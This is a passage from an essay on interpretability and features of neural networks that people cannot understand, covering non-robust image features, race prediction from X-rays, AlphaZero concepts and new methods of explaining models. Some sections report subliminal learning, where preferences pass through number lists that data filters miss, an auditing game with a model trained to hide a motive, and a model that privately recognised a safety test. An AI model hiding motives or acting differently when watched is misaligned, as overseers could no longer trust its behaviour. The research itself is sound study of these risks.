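A more basic challenge is that the faint features may be useful only for a particular way of learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built some pictures that contained mainly the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier, and others that contained mainly robust ones. They trained networks on these pictures with three methods that do not use labels: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognize two altered copies of a picture as the same; masked image modelling, which has it fill in missing patches; and diffusion, which has it remove noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned.

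They measure relative usefulness, which is the accuracy reached with one type of feature divided by the accuracy reached with ordinary pictures. These are some of their results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |

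On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than real features of the images.

That conclusion depends on what "real" means. A pattern that separates frogs from trucks may not help a network fill in a missing patch, but a classifier trained with labels can still depend on it. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such a pattern predicts the right answer in unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues do give a good reason not to assume that every network uses the same non-robust features. They also extracted these features from networks trained without labels, but those did not carry over to other training methods either. Each way of training may therefore produce its own set.

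The effect seems to extend beyond photographs of animals and trucks to medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections that included tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound images. On tissue slides, the network trained on relabelled pictures reached 59% accuracy, averaged over the classes, where guessing would give 11%. On X-rays for pneumonia it reached 82%, against 50% for guessing. They chose the target classes at random, so leakage of visible features may account for part of this accuracy. They also used pictures only 32 pixels on a side, and a radiologist would miss a lot at that resolution anyway.

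Training networks to ignore features that tiny changes can reverse lowered their accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 percentage points, but on most of the collections it improved accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images. An ordinary medical classifier therefore seems to get a modest part of its accuracy from patterns that nobody can see, and those patterns tend to fail when image quality changes.

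### What people can partly see

People are sensitive to some patterns that look like noise. Buckner describes experiments in which Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people machine-made images that look meaningless but that networks classify with high confidence. When people had to choose the label they thought a computer had given, they did better than chance on most of the images. Another group found that a small alteration designed to fool networks could also mislead people who saw the picture only briefly.

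Zhou and Firestone's images belong with the visible but unnamed features. People responded to something in them, but they only had to choose from a list, as with the planted triggers, and would not have offered "armadillo" or "bagel" unprompted. They could also guess the network's label without knowing what in the image caused it. Most of these images were plainly visible patterns, so the result is little evidence about changes of 2 steps in 255.

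Some features are invisible to people only because they are too faint. Networks have reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes using photographs filtered so heavily that they look plain grey to people. Increasing the contrast of the filtered photographs makes ordinary outlines and textures visible again.

### Race in medical images

In the most discussed case from medicine, neural networks predicted patients' race from images that radiologists thought did not show it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained the networks to predict self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than a biological category. On chest X-rays the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, even on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary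 of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* (2024).

Gichoya and colleagues tested a series of ordinary explanations:

| Possible explanation | Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density, in mammograms | Density and age | 0.61 |
| Different rates of disease | Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Several factors together | Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
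| Signs of disease in the image | X-rays of patients with no finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94–0.96 |

The factors in the first four rows predict race poorly on their own. The high figures in the last two rows show that networks can still predict race when the suspected cause is absent or reduced. Differences between scanners, suspected in the hip-fracture case, are also an unlikely explanation, because networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital still performed well.

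These tests do not fully rule out bone or disease as explanations. Clipping the brightest areas may not have removed all trace of bone, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge. A network they trained on data in which each group had the same distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing data often means discarding images, which could explain part of the drop, but disease may explain some of it too.

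The researchers also failed to locate the signal. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. When they covered the regions that attribution maps had marked, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. The network still predicted race better than chance when they shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels. It also performed well when they filtered out everything except fine detail, even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

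This case is hard to assign to one of the four kinds. The filtered X-rays show that at least some of the signal is too faint for people to perceive. But the signal remains in tiny, coarse pictures as well as in fine detail, so it probably consists of many separate cues. When several cues carry the same information, an investigator learns little by removing one at a time, as the watermark and border example showed.

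Many weak cues can add up to a very accurate prediction. Suppose that each cue follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and that the cues are independent. If one cue alone has an AUC of *A*, then *n* of them together have

*AUC = Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(A))*

where *Φ(z)* is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations. With *A* = 0.60, which is barely better than guessing, 55 cues give an AUC of 0.97. Each might be something a radiologist could name, such as a slight difference in the shape of a rib, and yet no one could weigh all 55 by eye. If this is what the networks do, the feature is too complex to hold in mind but contains nothing mysterious. Nobody has shown that it is, and the workshop summary still described the explanation as unknown, suggesting that general health and severity of disease might be involved.

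*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) examined networks that predict race from magnetic resonance images of the heart. The networks responded most to areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. They remained accurate when the researchers removed the heart from the images, and were less accurate when the images were cropped tightly around it. People can see and name fat under the skin, so experts may overlook a feature that they are able to understand. This doesn't show that fat explains the earlier X-ray results, where body-mass index barely helped to predict race.

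Race is one of several properties that networks have unexpectedly detected in medical images. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) mentions networks that predict a patient's sex, smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and others that predict a patient's level of pain from knee X-rays.

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' race from medical images, which proves that the images contain this information. It does not show that a network trained to find disease depends on it. They suggest that diagnostic models use the information to produce different results for different groups, and they cite earlier work that found such disparities, but they did not test whether the models use it. An experiment that altered only the racial signal would show whether a model depends on it, but nobody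 can run that experiment without knowing what the signal is.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, in which one language model passed a preference to another through lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
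2. They ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of these replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it answers "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less reliably in models whose parameters are public. Someone reading the numbers would find no mention of cats, and filtering the text for harmful or unusual content would not help either.

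Later research has partly located the signal. Schrodi and colleagues found that it depends on the places in a sequence where the teacher and the student would choose different digits. When they left those digits out of training, the effect disappeared. Zur and colleagues suggested that some words and numbers are linked inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely.

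Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each table of original parameters *W₀* unchanged and learns a simple correction to it:

*W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A*

Here *A* and *B* are two much smaller tables, *α* sets the strength of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million values, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

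With a teacher model that preferred wolves, the student named wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% for the original model. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the parameters directly. Their explanation is that, at some ranks, the easiest correction that reproduces the teacher's digits also reproduces its preference, while a less restricted student can learn the digits alone.

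The effect also depended on context. Students fine-tuned with the standard instruction "You are Qwen" mostly lost the preference when the test omitted it. Applying the correction only while the model was processing the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

The effect is an artifact in the sense that it comes from the training method and not from anything about cats or wolves. But it can be strong. With an instruction that mentioned ChatGPT in both training and testing, students named wolves up to 98% of the time. LoRA is also widely used, so developers could encounter the effect in practice. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether LoRA explains Cloud and colleagues' most consistent results.

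This feature is visible, since anyone can read the numbers, but it has no name. Unlike a friend's walk, it may have no meaning outside a particular model. Someone with access to both models could point to the digits that carry the preference, but the connection between those digits and cats lies in the models' parameters. The fault is also in the training data rather than in the inputs a finished model receives, and an auditor might read every example the model learned from and still not know why it likes cats.

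### Complexity and missing concepts

The evidence for features too complex to hold in mind is mostly indirect. Buckner points to Go and protein folding, two problems on which networks have overtaken human experts. In Go, a strategy can involve stones across the whole board. Protein folding involves so many interactions between parts of the molecule that philosophers used to cite it as a case where nobody could derive the overall shape from the chemistry of the parts. DeepMind's network AlphaFold nevertheless won an international prediction contest on its first attempt.

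Success at these tasks shows that a network can use more information than a person can follow, but each feature in the network may still be understandable, since a very long calculation can have simple steps. Likewise, the largest Gemma model can need 286,000 neurons for one token, which is too many for a person to follow, but each neuron may be understandable on its own.

Evidence for concepts that people lack is weaker still. Buckner approaches the question with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue," a word he defined to mean green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds examined later to be green. Willard Van Orman Quine suggested that evolution shaped people to notice categories like green because they were useful. A network has no such history, so it might sort the world into categories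 that predict well but seem arbitrary to people. "Grue" is not a concept that people lack, though, because anyone who knows the words "green" and "blue" can understand its definition. Nobody could yet define a missing concept in familiar terms.

Even a feature that predicts well and that people can't describe might not be a new concept. Buckner compares such features to lens flares, which can help someone work out where the sun was but come from the camera, not the scene. A network's strange features might also be products of how it learns. To show that one of them was a concept people lack, researchers would have to rule this out and show that the feature wasn't a long combination of ordinary ones. The experiments on faint patterns, X-rays and number sequences don't establish either of these things.

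## Whether such features limit what any explanation can do

Ilyas and colleagues gave an early version of the comprehension argument. Set out in steps, it is:

1. The network relies on a certain feature.
2. A faithful explanation of the network must mention that feature.
3. People cannot understand the feature.
4. Therefore, no explanation of the network is both faithful and understandable.

Ilyas and colleagues also warn that making explanations easier to read can hide features that help the network predict the answer. When a program draws the picture that a neuron responds to most strongly, the result often looks like colored static. Researchers commonly add a rule that favors smooth, natural-looking pictures, which may produce something recognizable, such as an ear. The static may have been the more accurate picture.

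The conclusion follows only if understanding an explanation requires understanding every feature it mentions. The explanation "the network answered 'frog' mainly because of pattern 4,117, which nobody can see" could be faithful, and a person could understand most of it. Whether that is good enough depends on what the person needs to do with it.

### How much depends on such features

The first premise is true of ordinary image classifiers, but it doesn't specify how much of their behaviour depends on features that people can't understand. The 43.7% accuracy in the relabelling experiment measures how well a network can do using faint patterns alone, not what share of an ordinary network's answers depends on them. Training medical classifiers to ignore such patterns lowered their accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. This drop is closer to the figure an auditor would want, but it may be too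 low, because a retrained network can make up some of the loss by relying more on visible features that carry the same information.

An explanation can also be faithful for some inputs and not for others. Suppose that a network decides between two answers by the sign of a score, and that the score is a simple sum:

*score = R + U*

Here *R* is the contribution of features that people understand and *U* the contribution of those they don't. If *U* is always between −*u* and *u*, the understandable features determine the answer whenever *R* is outside that range. For example, if *u* is 1 and *R* is 3, the score must be between 2 and 4, so the answer is the same whatever the value of *U*. If *R* were outside the range for 90% of inputs, the comprehension argument would rule out a full explanation of the exact scores, but it would rule out an explanation of the answers for only 10% of inputs.

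Real networks rarely add up their features so simply. The limit *u* would also have to hold for inputs that an attacker has designed, and adversarial examples suggest that *u* could be large. In the panda photograph, a change too small to see outweighed the visible features of the panda.

For language models, there is less evidence for the first premise. Cammarata's audits left 2–4% of neuron poles unexplained, but these may still be explainable.

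### Handling a feature without understanding it

The second premise is hard to deny, since an account that omits something the network uses is incomplete. But debugging doesn't always need a full account, because people can detect, measure and even remove a dependence without knowing what the feature is.

Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated removal in a separate experiment. They began with a robust network, one trained to resist tiny changes to its input, and used it to rebuild the training set:

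1. For each training photograph *x*, they recorded *g(x)*, the activations in the robust network's second-to-last layer.
2. They took another photograph, chosen without regard to the label of *x*.
3. They adjusted the pixels of this second photograph to produce a picture *x′* that makes the distance between *g(x′)* and *g(x)* as small as possible.
4. They stored *x′* with the label of *x*.

The new pictures keep the features that the robust network uses. Everything else in them comes from an unrelated photograph, so it should not help to predict the label. An ordinary network trained on these pictures was accurate on the normal test and also fairly resistant to adversarial changes. A training set built the same way, but with an ordinary network instead of the robust one, produced a network that was accurate but had almost no resistance. Building the pictures with the robust network had filtered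 out the faint patterns without identifying any of them.

This filter would keep a watermark, which is easy to see and hard to erase with a tiny change, and it could discard a faint but genuine sign of disease. Ilyas and colleagues also had to assume that step 3 leaves all other features unchanged, which they could not check.

Measuring a feature can likewise be very useful even if nobody understands it. In the X-ray case, researchers measured how well the signal for race survived cropping, filtering and a change of hospital, but they still don't know what the signal is. Someone debugging a fracture classifier could run the same tests on a feature the classifier depends on, and measure how much accuracy falls without that feature. The results may be enough to decide against using the classifier outside the hospital where it was trained.

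Knowing that a classifier depends on a feature is not enough to decide whether it should. Suppose that a hospital's fracture classifier relies on a faint texture near the bone, which might come from hairline cracks or from the way one scanner sharpens edges. If it comes from cracks, removing the dependence may cause the classifier to miss fractures. If it comes from the scanner, keeping the dependence may cause the classifier to fail when the hospital buys a new one. When nobody can see or describe the texture, a radiologist has no basis for deciding whether to remove the dependence.

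### Real features and artifacts

A pattern may also come partly from the cracks and partly from the scanner. Buckner argues that besides signal and noise there is a third possibility, an artifact, which is useful for prediction but comes partly from the process of observation. People tend to overlook this possibility and assume that a pattern that keeps predicting the right answer on new data must be a real property of the thing. While Buckner was working in Germany, he had visual migraines only in a particular forest on his cycling route, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. A migraine perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

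Another of his examples comes from signal processing. Engineers can approximate a signal that jumps between −1 and 1 by adding up sine waves:

*(4/π) · (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)*

Near each jump in the signal, the sum of waves overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, is therefore good evidence of where the signal jumps, but it is misleading about the signal's value there.

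The texture near the bone could be an artifact of this kind. Image compression can leave similar ripples beside sharp edges, and a break in a bone is a sharp edge. The fracture and the software would then together cause the ripples. A classifier could reasonably use them in a hospital that never changed its software, but it might fail anywhere else. This fits Buckner's view that whether something counts as an artifact depends on what people want to use it for.

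A pattern that people can't see can still be real rather than an artifact. Many animals have a type of colour receptor that people lack, and a bird with one may see a striking contrast in plumage that looks dull to people. A biologist who ignored that contrast might never work out why a mating display succeeds.

Buckner suggests three ways to distinguish artifacts from real features, none of which requires understanding the feature first. One is to study which design choices produce which kinds of feature, as engineers did when they traced checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images to the step size of one operation. Another is to check whether very different methods find the same feature. Li and colleagues' results count against non-robust features on this test, since networks trained without labels could make little use of them. The test works only if researchers vary whatever produces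 the artifact. A hundred different networks trained on images from one scanner might all pick up the same trace of that scanner.

The remaining test is to intervene in the world. To find out whether the texture is a sign of fracture, researchers might scan the same broken bones on several machines and see whether it appears on all of them. By contrast, altering an image to see whether the network's answer changes shows only what the network depends on. Buckner warns that intervention may be too much to require, because some sciences have to manage without it. Where these tests are possible, a hospital can use them to decide whether to trust a feature that no radiologist understands, but each feature might need its own study.

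### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

The third premise, that people can't understand the feature, may only mean that nobody has learned it yet. Chess offers a way to test this, because the best programs play much better than people and may use ideas that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles.

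They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the activations of AlphaZero's network. Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with others it had rejected, and looked for a direction that used few neurons and satisfied

*v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t*

where *z⁺(t)* and *z⁻(t)* are the activations after *t* moves of the chosen and rejected continuations. Such a direction might represent the reason for the choice.

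Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom picked the same moves as the final version, trained it on examples of each concept, and tested it on new examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them too well.

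Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
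| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal article gives the fourth grandmaster's second result as 7 of 15, but its percentages fit 7 of 16. So do the percentages in Schut's (2025) doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, which covers the same study.

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because changes in whole puzzles that fit this pattern and average would have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than the reported figure implies.

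The cause of the gain is also unclear. As Schut acknowledges, the study did not test the grandmasters on concepts they had not been taught, so they may have just learned to look for the kind of move a computer would play. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

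One puzzle shows what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance slightly exposed the opponent's king, so in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

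Grandmasters already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. This one was surprised by how AlphaZero combined these ideas, so the example is better evidence that experts can learn new combinations than that they can learn a concept unrelated to what they know. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas just beyond the experts' reach and kept only concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, so the study cannot show whether people could learn the concepts that were filtered out.

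The researchers could not state precisely what the puzzles for one concept had in common, so they calculated links between AlphaZero's concepts and ones that people had already named, such as control of space. The links carried some information, since a network trained on one concept did better on the concepts linked to it. But Schut found 180,609 of a possible 625,681 links, an average of more than 200 per concept. Many of them may be weak, but a definition with 200 parts would not help a person much.

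People may therefore be able to learn a concept from examples even when nobody can put it into words. This would help a radiologist who wanted to get better at finding fractures. It would help less with judging whether a feature is legitimate, because a person can learn to recognize a scanner's traces just as well as a sign of disease. AlphaZero's superior play is good evidence that its chess ideas are worth learning, but a high test score is not good evidence that a fracture classifier's ideas are.

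### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should coin new words for the concepts in AI models, as people often do for unfamiliar ideas. If researchers find a neuron that responds to positive and negative reviews and call it the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that the two probably differ.

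They accept that a long description in ordinary words may always be possible. But they reply that people need short names to think with, and that it would be hard to discuss houseboats and courthouses without the word "house".

Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the numbers for the new word, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses that word. In one experiment, they had Google's model Gemma write several answers to each question and score them itself. They then trained a new word, *good_M*, on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma scored its answers at 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely *good_M*" answers, and at 3.2 when asked for "extremely not *good_M*" ones.

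The gap is modest, but by using the new word and looking at the results, a person can learn something about Gemma's standard of quality that the English word "good" would not convey. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not *good_M*, Gemma refused to give one and warned about hazardous ingredients. The answers Gemma scored lowest were often refusals.

The next step was to ask the model what its new words mean. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or incorrect ones, and had Gemma describe them. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the effect it reproduced:

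*effect reproduced = (result with the description − ordinary result) / (result in the training examples − ordinary result)*

| Wording in the prompt | Average effect reproduced |
|---|---|
| The new word itself | 92% |
| A long description, compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire | 83% |
| The best single-word synonym that Gemma gave | 39% |
| The first synonym that Gemma gave | 25% |

Long descriptions usually reproduced a word's effect, but a description can do this without being accurate. For the word that meant "incorrect", the description was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to answer with a random word or a string of characters. It reproduced 127% of the word's effect. Random characters are an incorrect answer, but someone who read the description would not expect the fluent false statements that a word for "incorrect" could also produce.

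Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. When Gemma listed synonyms for a word that meant "in a single sentence", one of them was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened the median answer from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" is a common English word, so a person reading it in an explanation would not realize that it meant something different to the model.

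### Translating activations into sentences

A newer approach trains one model to put another's activations into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system made of three copies of the same language model. The first is the model under study, which stays unchanged. The second takes one of its activations and writes a passage of text. The third reads only that text and tries to reconstruct the activation:

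*activation → text → reconstructed activation*

Training adjusts the second and third copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. The idea is that if the third copy can rebuild an activation from a text, the text must contain most of the activation's information. Researchers don't need to know the correct description of any activation beforehand.

Anthropic tested the method in an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and an auditor won by identifying it as their single cause. Without access to the training data used to plant the motive, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Repeated attempts would make at least one correct answer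 more likely, but an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know which answer was correct.

The method has also been useful outside games. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and researchers used the texts to help find the training data responsible. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the texts showed signs that the model recognized the test, though it never wrote this in its answers. The figure was under 1% for conversations with real users.

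The texts can be false. One text said the conversation contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. People can catch this kind of mistake by checking the conversation, but they can't check a statement about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many texts and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, so running it on every word of a long conversation would take too much computation.

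A person could read a text with no obvious mistakes and still not understand the activation. Training rewards a text if the third copy can use it, whether or not a person would interpret it the same way. A text that listed all the activation's numbers in words would allow a perfect reconstruction but explain nothing. Some words might also act like "lack" and carry information that only the models use, which would be more misleading. One way to check is to paraphrase the text and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it does, the exact wording carried information beyond its ordinary meaning.

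The second copy is also a capable language model. If an activation encodes that an engineer with a secret is about to shut the model down, the second copy might infer that this is a test. The text would then include a suspicion that the original model never had. The contrast between 16% and under 1% does not rule this out, because the second copy would also be more likely to infer a test from a test scenario than from a real conversation.

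The most important problem for the comprehension argument is that the method always produces fluent text. If an activation contains a feature for which English has no words, the text will describe something similar or leave the feature out, and the reader will not notice. Ilyas and colleagues saw the same danger in natural-looking pictures. The reconstruction error shows that something is missing but not what it is.

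A better test of understanding is whether a person can use an explanation to predict what the network will do in new cases. The grandmasters did better on a test of this kind after studying, even without a description. Anthropic's auditors had thousands of readable words and usually missed the motive. Descriptions are still useful because they suggest what to test, as they did with the foreign-language answers.

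### Whether concepts become stranger or converge

How serious the problem becomes depends on how networks' concepts change as they improve. In *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by Olah, a leading interpretability researcher. Under this conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat better ones are harder because their concepts are confused. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like those of people, so the models become easier to understand again. Beyond human ability, they become harder to understand because they use increasingly alien abstractions.

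The opposing conjecture is that capable learners converge on the same concepts because they are learning about the same world. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reject a version of it in which larger models and more data will eventually close the gap between machine and human concepts. They argue that adversarial examples will probably continue to exist, and that machines that surpass people will by definition know how to do things that people don't.

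Chess provides evidence for both conjectures. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations, even though it was trained without human games or any encouragement to play like a person. This is what convergence would predict. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level and found that human concepts were harder to read in its deeper layers, where accuracy fell to 50–65% from as much as 85% in the early layers. They interpret this as a drift toward alien representations. A simpler possibility is that the deeper layers keep only the information needed to choose a move, and drop information about the position that the network has already used.

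Schut and colleagues offer a rough measure of how far AlphaZero's concepts go beyond human ones. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through its network, then counted how many independent directions each set's activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%, and in another layer the difference was about 3%. A direction is not a concept, and the extra directions might matter a great deal. Still, the figures aren't evidence that most of AlphaZero's play lies outside what human games contain.

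Both conjectures can be right over different ranges of ability, since Olah's also predicts convergence up to about human level. Machines might also converge with each other but not with people. Adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in another, and the word "lack" shortened the answers of two models, although both came from Google and may have been trained on similar data.

If abstractions become more alien, the problem will affect science as well as debugging. *On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues, argues that a machine that correctly predicted every particle physics experiment would transform the field, but that physicists would not be satisfied until they understood how it made its predictions. Buckner raises the same worry about protein folding, and asks whether science has progressed if its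 successes leave people understanding no more than before.

### A fixed ceiling or a moving one

The third premise can mean that people don't understand a feature now, or that no person ever could. Only the second would permanently limit explanation, and nobody has shown that it is true of any feature. Researchers made invisible patterns visible by raising the contrast, world champions seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few examples, and Gemma could partly describe words it had learned only from examples.

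Under the first meaning, the limit on what an explanation can do rises as people learn and tools improve. It can also fall, because each new model may contain features that nobody has studied. Rules with hundreds of parts are likely to stay difficult however good the tools become.

Teaching also takes time, which brings back the problem of scale. The lower estimate for the neuron poles that Cammarata could not explain in Qwen3-32B is about 65,000. If an expert could learn to understand one of them in a day, learning them all would take

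*65,000 ÷ 250 working days a year = 260 working years*

A large team could share the work and finish within a year or two, but each member would understand only a small part of the network. To find out whether two features were dangerous in combination, someone who understood one would have to explain it to someone who understood the other.

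## Training networks so that there is less to find afterwards

Both arguments concern networks trained only to give correct answers. Developers can also train for readability, either by discouraging features that people can't understand or by limiting how many features a network combines. This usually lowers accuracy or takes more computing power, and no method so far addresses both arguments.

### Adversarial training

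Adversarial training makes a network favor features that survive small changes to the input. For each training example, an algorithm looks for the small change *δ* that does the most damage, and the network trains on the changed example. Training then minimizes

*average of [the largest value of L(x + δ, y) over all allowed δ]*

instead of the average of *L(x, y)*.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out what this does to a one-layer network, which multiplies each input *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results. If each input may change by up to *ε*, the most damaging change moves every input by *ε* against its weight. This reduces the margin by which the network is right by

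*ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)*

so a large weight now has a cost. They define a feature's strength as the size of the average of *y·xᵢ*, where *y* is the right answer, +1 or −1. Under certain assumptions, they prove that training tends to shrink the weights of features whose strength is below *ε*, and that the weights shrink faster the weaker the features are.

In the invented example of a faint pattern that separates cats from dogs, each pixel has a strength of 0.01. With *ε* at 0.02, training would push all 10,000 weights toward zero, even though the pixels together identify the animal almost perfectly. The network would lose a feature that people can't see and the accuracy that came from it.

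On small, simple images, Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training concentrated the attributions of deeper networks on fewer inputs, with little or no loss of accuracy. Accuracy drops more on harder tasks. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* by Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), an ordinary ImageNet classifier was right 74.0% of the time and an adversarially trained one 61.2%. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, adds that adversarial training widens the gaps in accuracy between classes. He also cites a test of six common defences against adversarial examples, all of which made it easier for an attacker to work out whether a particular record had been in the training data, which would be a serious concern for a hospital.

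Adversarial training makes the features of image classifiers easier to recognize. Wong and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activate a feature, and they used adversarially trained networks for their main illustrations because the pictures for ordinary networks were often hard to make sense of.

There is less reason to expect this benefit with other kinds of data. Chalasani and colleagues also got shorter attributions on a table describing mushrooms and another describing emails, but the columns of such tables already have names. With text, it isn't clear which changes count as small, since turning "not guilty" into "now guilty" alters one letter but reverses the meaning.

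Adversarial training addresses the comprehension argument only for faint features in images. It does little to address the scale argument, because a network can still depend on any number of features such as watermarks and bird feeders.

### Sparse decision layers

Wong and colleagues worked on the number of features instead. They treated a trained network as two parts, a long series of layers that computes features and a final linear layer that combines those features into a score for each class. They left the first part unchanged and fitted a new final layer with weights *β* by minimizing

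*prediction error + λ · [(1 − α)/2 · (sum of β²) + α · (sum of |β|)]*

The sum of absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger *λ* leaves fewer nonzero weights. *α* divides the penalty between the two sums. Layers were fitted with different values of *λ*, and the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best was chosen.

On ImageNet, the number of features each class used fell from 2,048 to 20–30, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. This left 20,000 to 30,000 connections between features and classes in the whole layer, down from about two million. Paid workers had already judged 5,000 such connections for the inventory of spurious features, so judging the whole layer would take only four to six times as much work. The removed connections have no influence, unlike those left out of the inventory, which each had some.

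The table shows how well each layer performed with only its strongest features for each class (ten for images, five for text), and with those features removed.

| Task | Final layer | All features | Strongest only | Without the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Mood of film reviews | Ordinary | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
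| Mood of film reviews | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
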